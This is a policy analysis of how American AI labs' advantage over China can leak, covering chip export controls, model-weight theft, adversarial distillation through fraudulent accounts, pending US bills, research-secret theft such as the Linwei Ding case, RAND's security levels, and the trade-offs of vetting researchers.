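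More chips would let the attackers search more programs for weaknesses at once. But an intelligence agency can start with the targets it cares about most, so the first few hundred copies of the model are likely to be worth more than the next few thousand. No realistic export control would deny the Chinese government 1,000 chips, so for this use, chip controls are almost no substitute for protecting the weights.

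**Mass commercial service** is the opposite case. A company with millions of customers needs enough chips to serve them all, and having the best model makes the shortage worse by attracting more customers. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1 in 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. In a commentary, RAND compares AI systems to virtual employees and argues that a country's compute determines how many it can put to work. RAND also wrongly predicted in that commentary that China would match American models in 2025, but its argument about deployment does not depend on that forecast.

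A Chinese company that could not sell a stolen model openly could still use it to train a smaller one of its own. That would give it a better product for the same number of chips, but it still could not offer a service on the scale of its American rivals'. Chip controls therefore reduce the commercial damage from a theft but do not eliminate it.

**Automated research** needs both a capable model and a large supply of chips. Some chips would run copies of the model, which would propose and write experiments, and others would run the experiments. A lab that used all its chips for the copies would have none left to test their ideas. The first copies could still be very useful to a Chinese lab, for instance by finding ways to use its existing chips more efficiently. With AI at this level, a theft would do lasting damage even under strict chip controls, though the amount of damage would depend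 on those controls.

Beijing could also give research priority over other uses of China's chips. America has several times as many chips as China, but American labs use many of theirs to serve customers. If Beijing moved most of China's chips to a single research project built on a stolen model, that project might have nearly as much research compute as one American lab. Chinese companies would have to give up much of their business, so Beijing would probably do this only if it believed research would soon decide the competition.

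### When chip controls can replace weight security

If the worry is that China will use a stolen model to win customers or run its economy, chip controls can provide much of the protection that weight security would. A lab can reasonably treat China's chip shortage as a reason for lighter security on an ordinary general-purpose model, especially if Chinese labs will soon have something as good. Protecting such a model at SL5 would slow the lab down a lot to prevent a loss that the shortage already limits.

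Limits on China's chip supply do not replace strict security for models that can hack or do research. A thief would need few chips to use a model that can hack, and the theft of a model that can do research could erase the current American lead at once. Labs are also most likely to hold these models back from the public, so a lab could apply its strictest measures to them without slowing down its other products.

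Successful chip controls also give labs more to lose from theft. If the controls helped extend America's lead from about seven months to the one or two years that Anthropic hopes for, a stolen model could stay ahead of China's own models for that long. Stealing a model would also save China more time, because a country with fewer chips takes longer to complete the same training run. A government that tightens export controls without improving security at the labs therefore makes each theft more valuable, even though it reduces the number of copies a thief can run.

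Weight security would still be needed if Washington loosened chip controls. If China received millions of H200s, its labs could train better models themselves, so a stolen model would save them less time. But they could run many more copies of it, and could serve customers and do research on a scale that the chip shortage now prevents. Chip controls are now the better protection against those uses, so loosening them would make Washington rely more on weight security.

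## Copying capabilities through a model's answers

A Chinese developer can also learn from American models by training its own model on their answers, a practice called distillation. RAND's security levels offer little help against it because they protect a model's weights, which distillation doesn't require.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a more capable model (the teacher) supplies training material for a less capable one (the student). Suppose a developer wants its model to write better software. It collects several hundred thousand programming tasks, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. It then runs the programs and discards the answers that fail. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining answers in the ordinary way, adjusting the student's weights to make each token the teacher wrote more likely.

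Google researchers introduced the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Their student model learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible output. But a customer of a language model usually sees only the words the teacher chose. An answer looks the same whether the teacher gave a word a 60% or 99% probability, so the student learns less from each example.

Distillation is a normal part of the AI business. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, gives the example of Google, which makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. She adds in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that academics often distil commercial models for research and that the labs mostly accept this. The dispute is about adversarial distillation,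 which is large-scale distillation through access that the model's owner has forbidden. American labs do not allow customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text and acquires broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines it for particular kinds of work. *Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four ways to use an American model during this training.

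A developer can ask the American model to write synthetic data, such as new tasks and worked solutions. This is valuable because good text on the internet is limited.

A developer copying a model through its answers can also collect its reasoning traces, the step-by-step working the model writes before it answers. By training its own model on these traces, the developer can teach it how to reach a result as well as what the result is. Many American labs hide their models' traces from customers for this reason.

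A third use is data cleaning. The American model picks out duplicates, errors and poor writing in training material the developer already has. The student may then improve without training on any text the American model wrote.

The American model can also grade the student's work in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works properly after translation into another programming language.

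These uses support each other. A model that never solves a problem never earns a reward, so it learns little from practising. If it first imitates a teacher's solutions, it may start to succeed some of the time and can then improve through its own attempts.

Guarding the weights does not prevent this kind of copying, because even if a lab met every SL5 requirement, its customers would still receive answers. Limiting outgoing data would not prevent it either. With a cap of one megabyte per second, a large weight file would take weeks to transfer, but about 250,000 tokens of text could still get out every second.

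Distillation also gives a developer much less than theft would. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot copy a model wholesale and only lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own. The developer still needs a pre-trained student model, chips and engineers. The student learns from the teacher's answers to the questions the developer asks, and it cannot learn from answers the teacher refuses to give. A lab that blocks its public model from helping with serious hacking therefore also makes its hacking abilities harder to distil, whereas a thief with the weights could remove the block.

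### What American companies and agencies allege

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude that it judged to be distillation. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them, according to *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and used Claude as a grader. Moonshot focused more on Claude's use of software tools, and MiniMax on its coding.

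Copying can start soon after a model comes out. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and CNAS reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 learned from 6.4 billion tokens in supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates good examples.

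A third of the Claude tokens is 50 to 133 billion, or 8 to 21 times as many as in R1's set. That is about one order of magnitude, although CNAS concludes that even a third would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". DeepSeek collected much less than a third, since MiniMax alone made about four-fifths of the exchanges. The comparison is also loose because R1's set contained only examples that DeepSeek had chosen to keep, while an exchange with Claude may consist largely of a long prompt or a failed attempt.

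Lambert's upper figure of 400 billion tokens would nevertheless take up 1.6 terabytes at about four bytes a token, nearly as much as the weight file of a model with a trillion weights. Developers use many trillions of words in pre-training, however, so this text would mainly help with post-training. Lambert thought that such quantities could meaningfully improve that phase.

Two other American companies made similar reports in the same month. Google described a single campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not name those responsible. By Lambert's method, the campaign would come to between 1 billion and 2.5 billion tokens. OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. In testimony to the committee, Mahmood quotes OpenAI's charge that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract American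 capabilities.

There is little reason to doubt that distillation happens on a large scale, even though all three companies compete with the firms they accuse and outsiders cannot inspect their logs. Anthropic alone decided which exchanges counted as distillation. But the companies reported similar behaviour separately, and some people in China have said much the same. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

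The US government took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum attributing campaigns to distil American models mainly to actors based in China (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

In July a senior White House official made a more specific charge, that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, CyberScoop). The dates suggest that Fable's answers could have contributed to only part of K3's training. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released K3 in July, which left time to use the answers in post-training but not in pre-training, which takes months.

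K3 also beat Fable 5 on 12 of the benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. A model that only imitates another should rarely outperform it, so Moonshot probably contributed a good deal of its own work, unless it tuned K3 to those tests.

The strongest official claim came on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three firms that Anthropic had named, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This wording does not imply that Beijing ordered or ran the campaigns.

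The agencies also inferred from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement" to it. CNAS similarly argues that so much effort would be a remarkable strategic error if it were not worthwhile. The effort shows that the companies value American models' answers, but a company may spend heavily on something that supplies only a modest part of its progress, especially when the alternative is paying experts to write the same material.

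Some details in the advisory are reasons to read it cautiously. It lists GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to use. There is strong public evidence that the campaigns took place, but much weaker evidence that they were important. The agencies may have secret evidence that supports their broader claim.

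### How much distillation helps

A method of catching up narrows the gap only if it helps the trailing lab more than the leading one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to labs with about a tenth of their rivals' computing power. Many Chinese labs are in this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Epoch AI considers three ways for poorer labs to compete with richer ones: inventing better methods, copying the richer labs' methods, or training on the answers of their models, which is called distillation. Epoch expects little relative gain from invention, because testing new ideas takes compute and the richer labs can also pay more for talent. It has similar doubts about copying methods, because the richer labs can copy them too. Distillation is the most promising of the three because it mainly helps the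 lab with the weaker model. But it only helps a lab catch up, so a lab that wants to overtake the frontier needs advances of its own.

The best measurements of distillation come from DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compares the results on two sets of competition math problems (AIME and MATH) and a set of hard science questions (GPQA).

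| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to its teacher on all three tests. The smallest still did well on MATH, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and a hundred or more on MATH. Anyone who judged distillation by MATH alone would greatly overestimate what it can do.

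These results also show distillation under unusually good conditions. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning traces, whereas American labs often hide their models' traces. Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the students. All three tests consist of short questions with definite answers, but much of the current competition is over long tasks such as building software.

Other evidence covers a wider range of abilities but is harder to interpret. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they come from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56%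 of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that test factual recall.

Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can help a lab as much as having several times more compute, but probably not ten times more. It also concludes that distillation alone is unlikely to produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task. For that, a developer also has to run large-scale reinforcement learning with its own practice problems and chips.

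IFP's figures imply a gain of similar size. IFP estimates that distillation halves the 13-month lead that America would otherwise get from its 16-to-1 advantage in compute. That advantage is four doublings of compute. If each doubling adds the same number of months, halving the lead cancels two doublings, so distillation would be worth as much to Chinese labs as four times the compute. This supports Epoch's conclusion only mildly, since IFP's figures are also rough.

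If IFP is right, ending distillation would eventually lengthen the American lead from about half a year to about a year. The lead would grow gradually, because Chinese labs would keep the models they had already trained. Even if those labs stopped improving, the lead would grow by only one month each month.

One of two further benefits CNAS names for China is that American chips generate the answers, which leaves Chinese chips free for other work. This frees little compute, since generating the 400 billion tokens in the earlier example would take 0.016% of the compute used to train the model. Chinese labs gain far more from the quality of the answers than from not having to compute them.

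The other benefit could be larger. Once a Chinese developer has trained on American answers and published its model, other Chinese developers can freely distil from that model. If an American lab shut out five of the six accused companies, all six might therefore continue to improve, although answers copied second-hand would probably be less useful.

To measure the benefit properly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. No analyst has the Chinese developer's starting model, its private training data or the answers it collected, and CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments could show how the benefit changes with the distillation method and the size of the student model, but the results might not hold for the largest models.

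Chinese models come closest to American ones in mathematics, science and programming, and lag further behind on unfamiliar abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern if mathematics and programming are easier to distil. But as CNAS acknowledges, Chinese companies may instead have focused their limited resources on the abilities that customers pay for.

Toner judged in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind American labs. She considers several other causes at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese scientists and other ways of acquiring American technology. The three agencies reached nearly the opposite view in September. They wrote later and may know more, but they published evidence only of how much Chinese companies collected, not of how much their models improved.

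Toner's judgement fits the published evidence better. If distillation provides a gain equal to several times more compute, it would explain much of how Chinese labs stay within six to eight months of the frontier. It would not explain how they built models good enough to learn from American models' answers, or how they designed the training that followed. Anyone who assumed that Chinese progress would stop without distillation would probably overestimate how far tighter security could extend the American lead.

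### Defences and their commercial cost

A lab can defend a model against distillation by making its answers harder to collect or less useful for training a student model. The agencies recommend both, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They advise companies to check customers' identities more thoroughly and look for accounts that use a model in ways no ordinary customer would. Companies that suspect distillation can vary the model's answers, show less reasoning or pass the customer to a weaker model without saying so. Once they have confirmed it, they can alter the answers.

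These measures slow a lab's research very little, because its own staff can still use the model without the restricted access and isolated networks that strict weight security requires. The main downsides are lost sales, annoyed customers and the engineering time the work takes. Competition with China is therefore a weaker reason to avoid these defences than to avoid measures that slow experiments, unless the lost revenue would have paid for the next model.

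The commercial cost could still be considerable. Toner warns that many measures against distillation would also flag honest customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distillation campaign, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 950 that were distilling and 9,990 that were not. If the lab quietly gave all of them worse answers, it would do so to more than ten honest customers for every distilling account. A business that noticed the decline without knowing the cause might move to a competitor, possibly a Chinese one.

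Hiding reasoning traces affects every customer. People who use a model for legal or scientific work may want to check how it reached its conclusion, which is harder with only a short summary. Stricter identity checks discourage some new customers, and smaller American developers have fewer staff to carry them out.

A lab protects a model best by not selling it at all. Epoch AI notes that distillation becomes much harder if labs keep their strongest models for themselves or chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the lab then loses the revenue from wider sales and gives spies more reason to steal the weights.

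Labs could detect more copying if they compared what they saw, but they are unsure what American law allows. CNAS points to antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, and to the Stored Communications Act, which limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. It wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that labs may exchange technical warning signs without passing on the content of customers' prompts. Some cloud companies that resell access to the labs' models also promise customers that the labs will not see their data, and fuller sharing could weaken that promise, which helps them win business.

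CNAS proposes that the National Security Agency help labs by telling them who is behind suspicious accounts. Toner also favours sharing intelligence, because it helps against other kinds of misuse, such as fraud and hacking. But she worries that a campaign aimed only at distillation would take staff away from protecting weights and research secrets. A lab's security team is small enough to face this trade-off.

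An article in Just Security argues that no private defence will be enough, because companies that copy a model this way lose almost nothing when a lab catches them and can expect large benefits from trying again. It calls for the government to punish these companies, but that depends on whether American law gives it a good way to do so.

### An uncertain legal position

Distillation that violates a lab's terms of service is a breach of contract, but it is less clear that it amounts to theft. A trade secret loses its protection once its owner reveals it, and a lab reveals its model's answers to every customer. Toner thinks distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it let a developer recreate a competitor's training data. Just Security calls it a novel question whether answers collected in bulk qualify as trade secrets.

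Prosecutors may have a stronger case over the use of the accounts than over the copying of the answers. Federal law forbids unauthorised access to computers, and Just Security says this law applies more directly where someone used false credentials. CNAS adds that using them may also be wire fraud. But the people responsible are mostly in China and unlikely to appear in an American court.

American labs also trained their own models on material from the internet, in ways whose legality is disputed, which makes it harder for them to argue that learning from someone else's published text is theft. Johnson describes the question of who owns the data in AI systems as fraught. The labs' own practices don't make it lawful for others to use fraudulent accounts.

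Just Security therefore prefers national security powers to the courts. It recommends starting with the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with controlled goods. If the listed companies continued copying, the president could restrict their use of American cloud computing, and finally cut them off from the American financial system. The article concedes that China could retaliate by limiting exports of critical minerals, for which America has few substitutes.

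Adding a company to the Entity List may achieve little on its own. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025 for its role in modernising China's military. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. One reason a listing may not prevent this is that the list governs exports, and the department did not count access to a model over the internet as an export when CNAS wrote in June. CNAS wants Congress to close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

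### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

On 15 April, Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the main bill on distillation, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers only closed American models, since anyone may download an open one. The State Department would regularly assess which foreign companies were extracting these models' capabilities and publish the companies' names. The officials who manage the Entity List would then have to decide whether to add those companies to it, and the president could block the companies' assets. None of these provisions requires American labs to improve their security, so the bill would not slow the labs down.

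Distillation makes up for some of the compute that Chinese developers lack, but they still have to train a model on the answers they collect. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, therefore overstates the case when it says that Chinese companies distil American models instead of training their own, and that the bill would close this loophole in the chip controls. A public list would not stop a company that had already accepted the risk of exposure. The financial sanctions would be a more serious threat, particularly to a company such as Alibaba with large interests abroad.

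The bill's definition of an attack has also drawn criticism. Unnamed experts cited in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026), say it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These are private contracts that a company can rewrite whenever it likes, so a lab could change which conduct exposes a foreign company to federal sanctions. They would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each company it names, so that the government does not depend on accusations from that company's American competitors.

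The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, a week after its introduction. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that it would cost about $35 million through 2031, a tiny sum by federal standards. Congress had still not passed it by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged it to do so. By 1 December, lawmakers were trying to add several AI measures to the annual defence bill, but those listed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dealt with chips.

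MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that Representatives Harrigan and Whitesides introduced a second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October. Under the bill, NIST would work with industry to define distillation attacks and write standards for detecting and preventing them. The standards would be voluntary, so each lab could still decide how many honest customers to inconvenience. The bill sets no deadline for writing them.

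Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. The unanimous committee vote suggests that support for punishing distillation could survive the change of majority, though the new committees may want a narrower definition or different penalties.

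## Research secrets and researchers that move to China

Distillation gives a Chinese lab an American model's answers, but not the methods the American lab used to build the model. Those methods can reach China through hackers, employees who copy documents, or researchers who take jobs there and remember what they worked on. Security can block some of the hacking and copying, but it can do much less to stop researchers from using what they remember.

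### Why a method is harder to guard than a model

Dean rates a lab's protection of secrets by how well it guards the most important ten kilobytes of its new information each month, roughly 1,600 words of plain text. As with weights, the lab needs a 95% chance of stopping attackers of the matching grade, here from getting more than one of those kilobytes. He puts the ratio of two terabytes of weights to that one kilobyte at about a million to one, but it is two billion to one. Because secrets are so small, limits on outgoing data give them almost no protection.

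A thief may be able to steal research secrets without using a computer. Dean thought that about 1,000 employees could probably reproduce important secrets from memory, and that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain some. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The most valuable methods are not always the hardest to steal, so a lab cannot rely on protecting only a few obvious assets.

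Competitors can also learn about some methods from a lab's products. Once a lab sells a model that reasons step by step before it answers, they know that the approach works and can try to reproduce it. A lab has a better chance of keeping a small improvement to the training process secret, because the improvement may leave no visible trace in the finished model.

Labs may be making their know-how easier to steal by writing more of it down. Lohn gives the example of advanced chipmaking machines, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and take decades of experience to keep running. Companies are now recording such experience so that AI agents can use it, which also lets hackers copy it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an AI coding assistant with access to all of a lab's code might show employees secrets from projects they don't have permission to see.

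### RAND's five levels for protecting methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their scale on a May 2025 workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts. They listed 44 ways to steal a method and asked the experts which attackers could use each one. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal too much at conferences or in casual conversation. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

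| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private test versions of the lab's models | Minimal |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | Encrypted devices, access by role, security training, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Sensitivity labels on documents, no personal devices or removable drives for research, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
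| 4 | Routine state operations | Isolated networks, soundproofed and shielded rooms, review of publications and social media posts, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere | Likely to reshape the organisation |
| 5 | Top-priority state operations | Government-style clearances, separate suppliers for different projects, all work on the secrets at approved sites | Likely to reshape the organisation, with security ahead of convenience |

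The scale relies mainly on compartments, which are groups of people who share one set of secrets and can't see the others. At the second level, colleagues are just in the habit of telling each other only what they need to know. At the third, the lab formally lists each compartment's members, has them sign separate confidentiality agreements and sets its computers to check the list. At the fourth, encryption and the operating system keep the compartments apart, so even an administrator in one can't read another's files. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

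Compartments limit how much a single spy can take, even if the lab never identifies the spy. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more over methods than over weights, because protecting methods requires a lab to restrict conversations and documents as well as a few servers. The fifth level would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

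The experts broadly agreed on the first two levels of the scale and on the value of compartments. Most of those with a background in intelligence considered soundproofed and shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that such rooms were worth the money. Supporters of the measures that would slow research most did not generally deny the severe disruption, and critics did not generally deny the need for strong security. They disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified that much disruption, a question the scale is not meant to settle.

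### What thieves have taken so far

In 2023 an intruder stole information about how OpenAI develops its technology from the company's internal messages, according to Toner. She cites a New York Times report, "A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too", which describes Chinese theft as a future danger rather than what happened in this case. The intruder did not need access to the servers holding the company's model weights, so protecting only those servers would not have prevented the theft.

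In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Toner thinks much of the data could help train advanced models. Labs pay for carefully chosen examples written by people, and a rival that stole them would not have to commission its own. Even a lab that protected its own buildings perfectly could lose such material through a supplier.

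The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is much better documented because it went to trial. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that carries data between them. The department does not list model weights or instructions for training a particular model among the stolen secrets.

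While still at Google, Ding also founded an AI company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. A Zhisuan document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* said the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

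In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions. He found insufficient evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government or known that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a Chinese government recruitment program, but only in late 2023, months after the uploads for which the jury convicted him.

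The theft convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the usual range of zero to six months. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Unless the appeal succeeds, the case proves that an employee stole secrets for a Chinese venture, but not that he knowingly worked for the Chinese state.

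On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms. The department says MiraclePlus provided Zhisuan's first funding. MiraclePlus denies this, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Beijing says China's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

The case is worrying partly because Ding does not seem to have been a skilled spy, and a trained agent could presumably do better. Law360 reports in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* that the August ruling called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". He still copied files for about a year. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while Ding was in China, so that he would appear to be at the office. Third-level measures such as software that detects bulk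 copying and unusual behaviour might have caught Ding, but they would be less useful against someone who memorised one idea a month.

It is harder to say what China gained. Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could open the documents and that nobody had proved any commercial use of them, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected that defence, but stealing the documents could be a crime even if they were useful to no one. None of the three cases shows that a leading Chinese lab improved a model with stolen material. The cases do show that thieves can reach research information, and that security designed only to protect model weights would miss all three kinds of loss.

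### Hiring, publication and recruitment programs

Methods also reach China legally. Google's researchers published the transformer, and the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback published their technique, so Chinese developers could read about both. The weights of open models can also reveal some of the methods used to build them. This now helps American labs as well, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

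Toner says that researchers often carry algorithmic secrets in their heads when they move between companies and countries. A researcher who takes a job in China may lawfully use general skills learned in America, but not confidential documents. A skill is hard to distinguish from a secret when the secret is one good idea, and companies can't check what a departing employee remembers. They can use confidentiality agreements and exit interviews to remind people of their duties, but an American court has little power over someone who has settled in China.

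Recruiting researchers from abroad is Chinese state policy. Lohn says Beijing has used both rewards, such as the Thousand Talents Program, and coercion, as in Operation Fox Hunt, its campaign to make certain people abroad return to China. A researcher can accept a well-paid post through a talent program without stealing anything, but a program that rewards applicants for what they can bring to China gives dishonest ones a reason to bring an employer's secrets. In his application to a Shanghai program, Ding promised to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure.

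These routes call for different responses. A lab can defend itself against hackers, watch for employees who copy files, and decide what to publish. But it can't forbid people to change jobs, so its best protection against lawful departures is to give employees reasons to stay and to limit how many of its secrets any one person knows.

A lab can also keep its methods secret without hiding the dangers of its models. Toner lists information that governments and the public need, such as the results of safety tests and how far AI has automated a lab's own research, and finds little overlap with the trade secrets a rival would want. But the reviews of employees' publications and social media posts at RAND's fourth level could make it harder for staff to speak out about risks. RAND's second level includes protection for whistleblowers, which a lab would need to keep as its other rules became stricter.

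### How long a leaked method stays useful

A leaked method, like a stolen model, helps a Chinese lab only until the lab would have caught up on its own. Catching up on a method may take weeks or years, so the value of any one leak is hard to predict.

The pace of past progress gives a rough estimate of how much a large leak would help. Suppose that better methods still halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, as they did until 2023, and that a Chinese lab's methods are seven months behind. If the lab suddenly obtained every American method from those seven months, it would need only 55% as much compute to train an equally good model, which is equivalent to having 1.8 times as many chips.

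That would still leave American labs well ahead, because dividing America's five- to tenfold compute advantage by 1.8 leaves an advantage of about three to five and a half times. The true gain from a leak would probably be smaller, because some of those seven months of methods would already have been published or discovered in China. On these figures, even a complete leak would help Chinese labs less than distillation, which IFP's estimates imply is equivalent to having about four times the compute.

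A spy who kept sending new methods would preserve this gain for China but not increase it, because the Chinese lab would only stay level with American methods. The case for protecting methods becomes much stronger as labs automate their research. If AI tripled the pace at which American labs improved their methods, seven months of secrets would contain 21 months of progress at the old pace. Those secrets would be worth as much as a sixfold increase in compute, enough to cancel most of America's advantage in chips.

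The benefit also depends on the kind of method. A new way to train very large models does little for a lab that doesn't have the chips to train one. Techniques for refining a finished model or running it more efficiently take much less computing power to apply, so they are the most useful to a lab short of chips. A thief without the necessary chips could also pass a method on to a lab that has them.

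Ding's material illustrates these limits. Toner says stolen chip designs are of little use without access to the most advanced factories, most of which belong to Taiwan's TSMC. The software that coordinates thousands of chips may have been more valuable, since a Chinese company could try to adapt the ideas to chips it already had. The company would still need engineers who could rewrite the software for different hardware.

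Chinese labs also invent their own methods, which shortens the useful life of American secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. They credit this partly to better methods, including distillation. The often-quoted training figure of $5.6 million covers only the final run, and analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek needed a lot of equipment as well as good ideas, and any lab trying to use stolen ideas would need the equipment too.

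### Whether vetting would drive away more than it protects

Employing fewer people with ties to China would be the simplest way to keep secrets from Chinese spies, but American labs would also lose many of the researchers they depend on. Nearly half of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China, though that figure does not show how many of them now work in America or how many will return to China.

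By Dean's figures for 2026, 20 of the 2,000 people with access to the leading American lab's most important secrets are informants. Suppose that 800 of the 2,000 are Chinese citizens and that they include all 20 informants, the assumption most favorable to banning Chinese citizens. A ban would remove every informant, but also 780 honest researchers, or 39 for each informant.

The ban could cause leaks too. If one in ten of the honest researchers took a job at a Chinese lab, 78 people would bring detailed knowledge of American methods with them, almost four times the original number of informants. Their knowledge would go out of date, whereas an informant who stayed would keep sending new secrets, so a ban might still reduce leaks in the long run. But the researchers would still be skilled after their secrets were outdated, and America would lose their future work to China.

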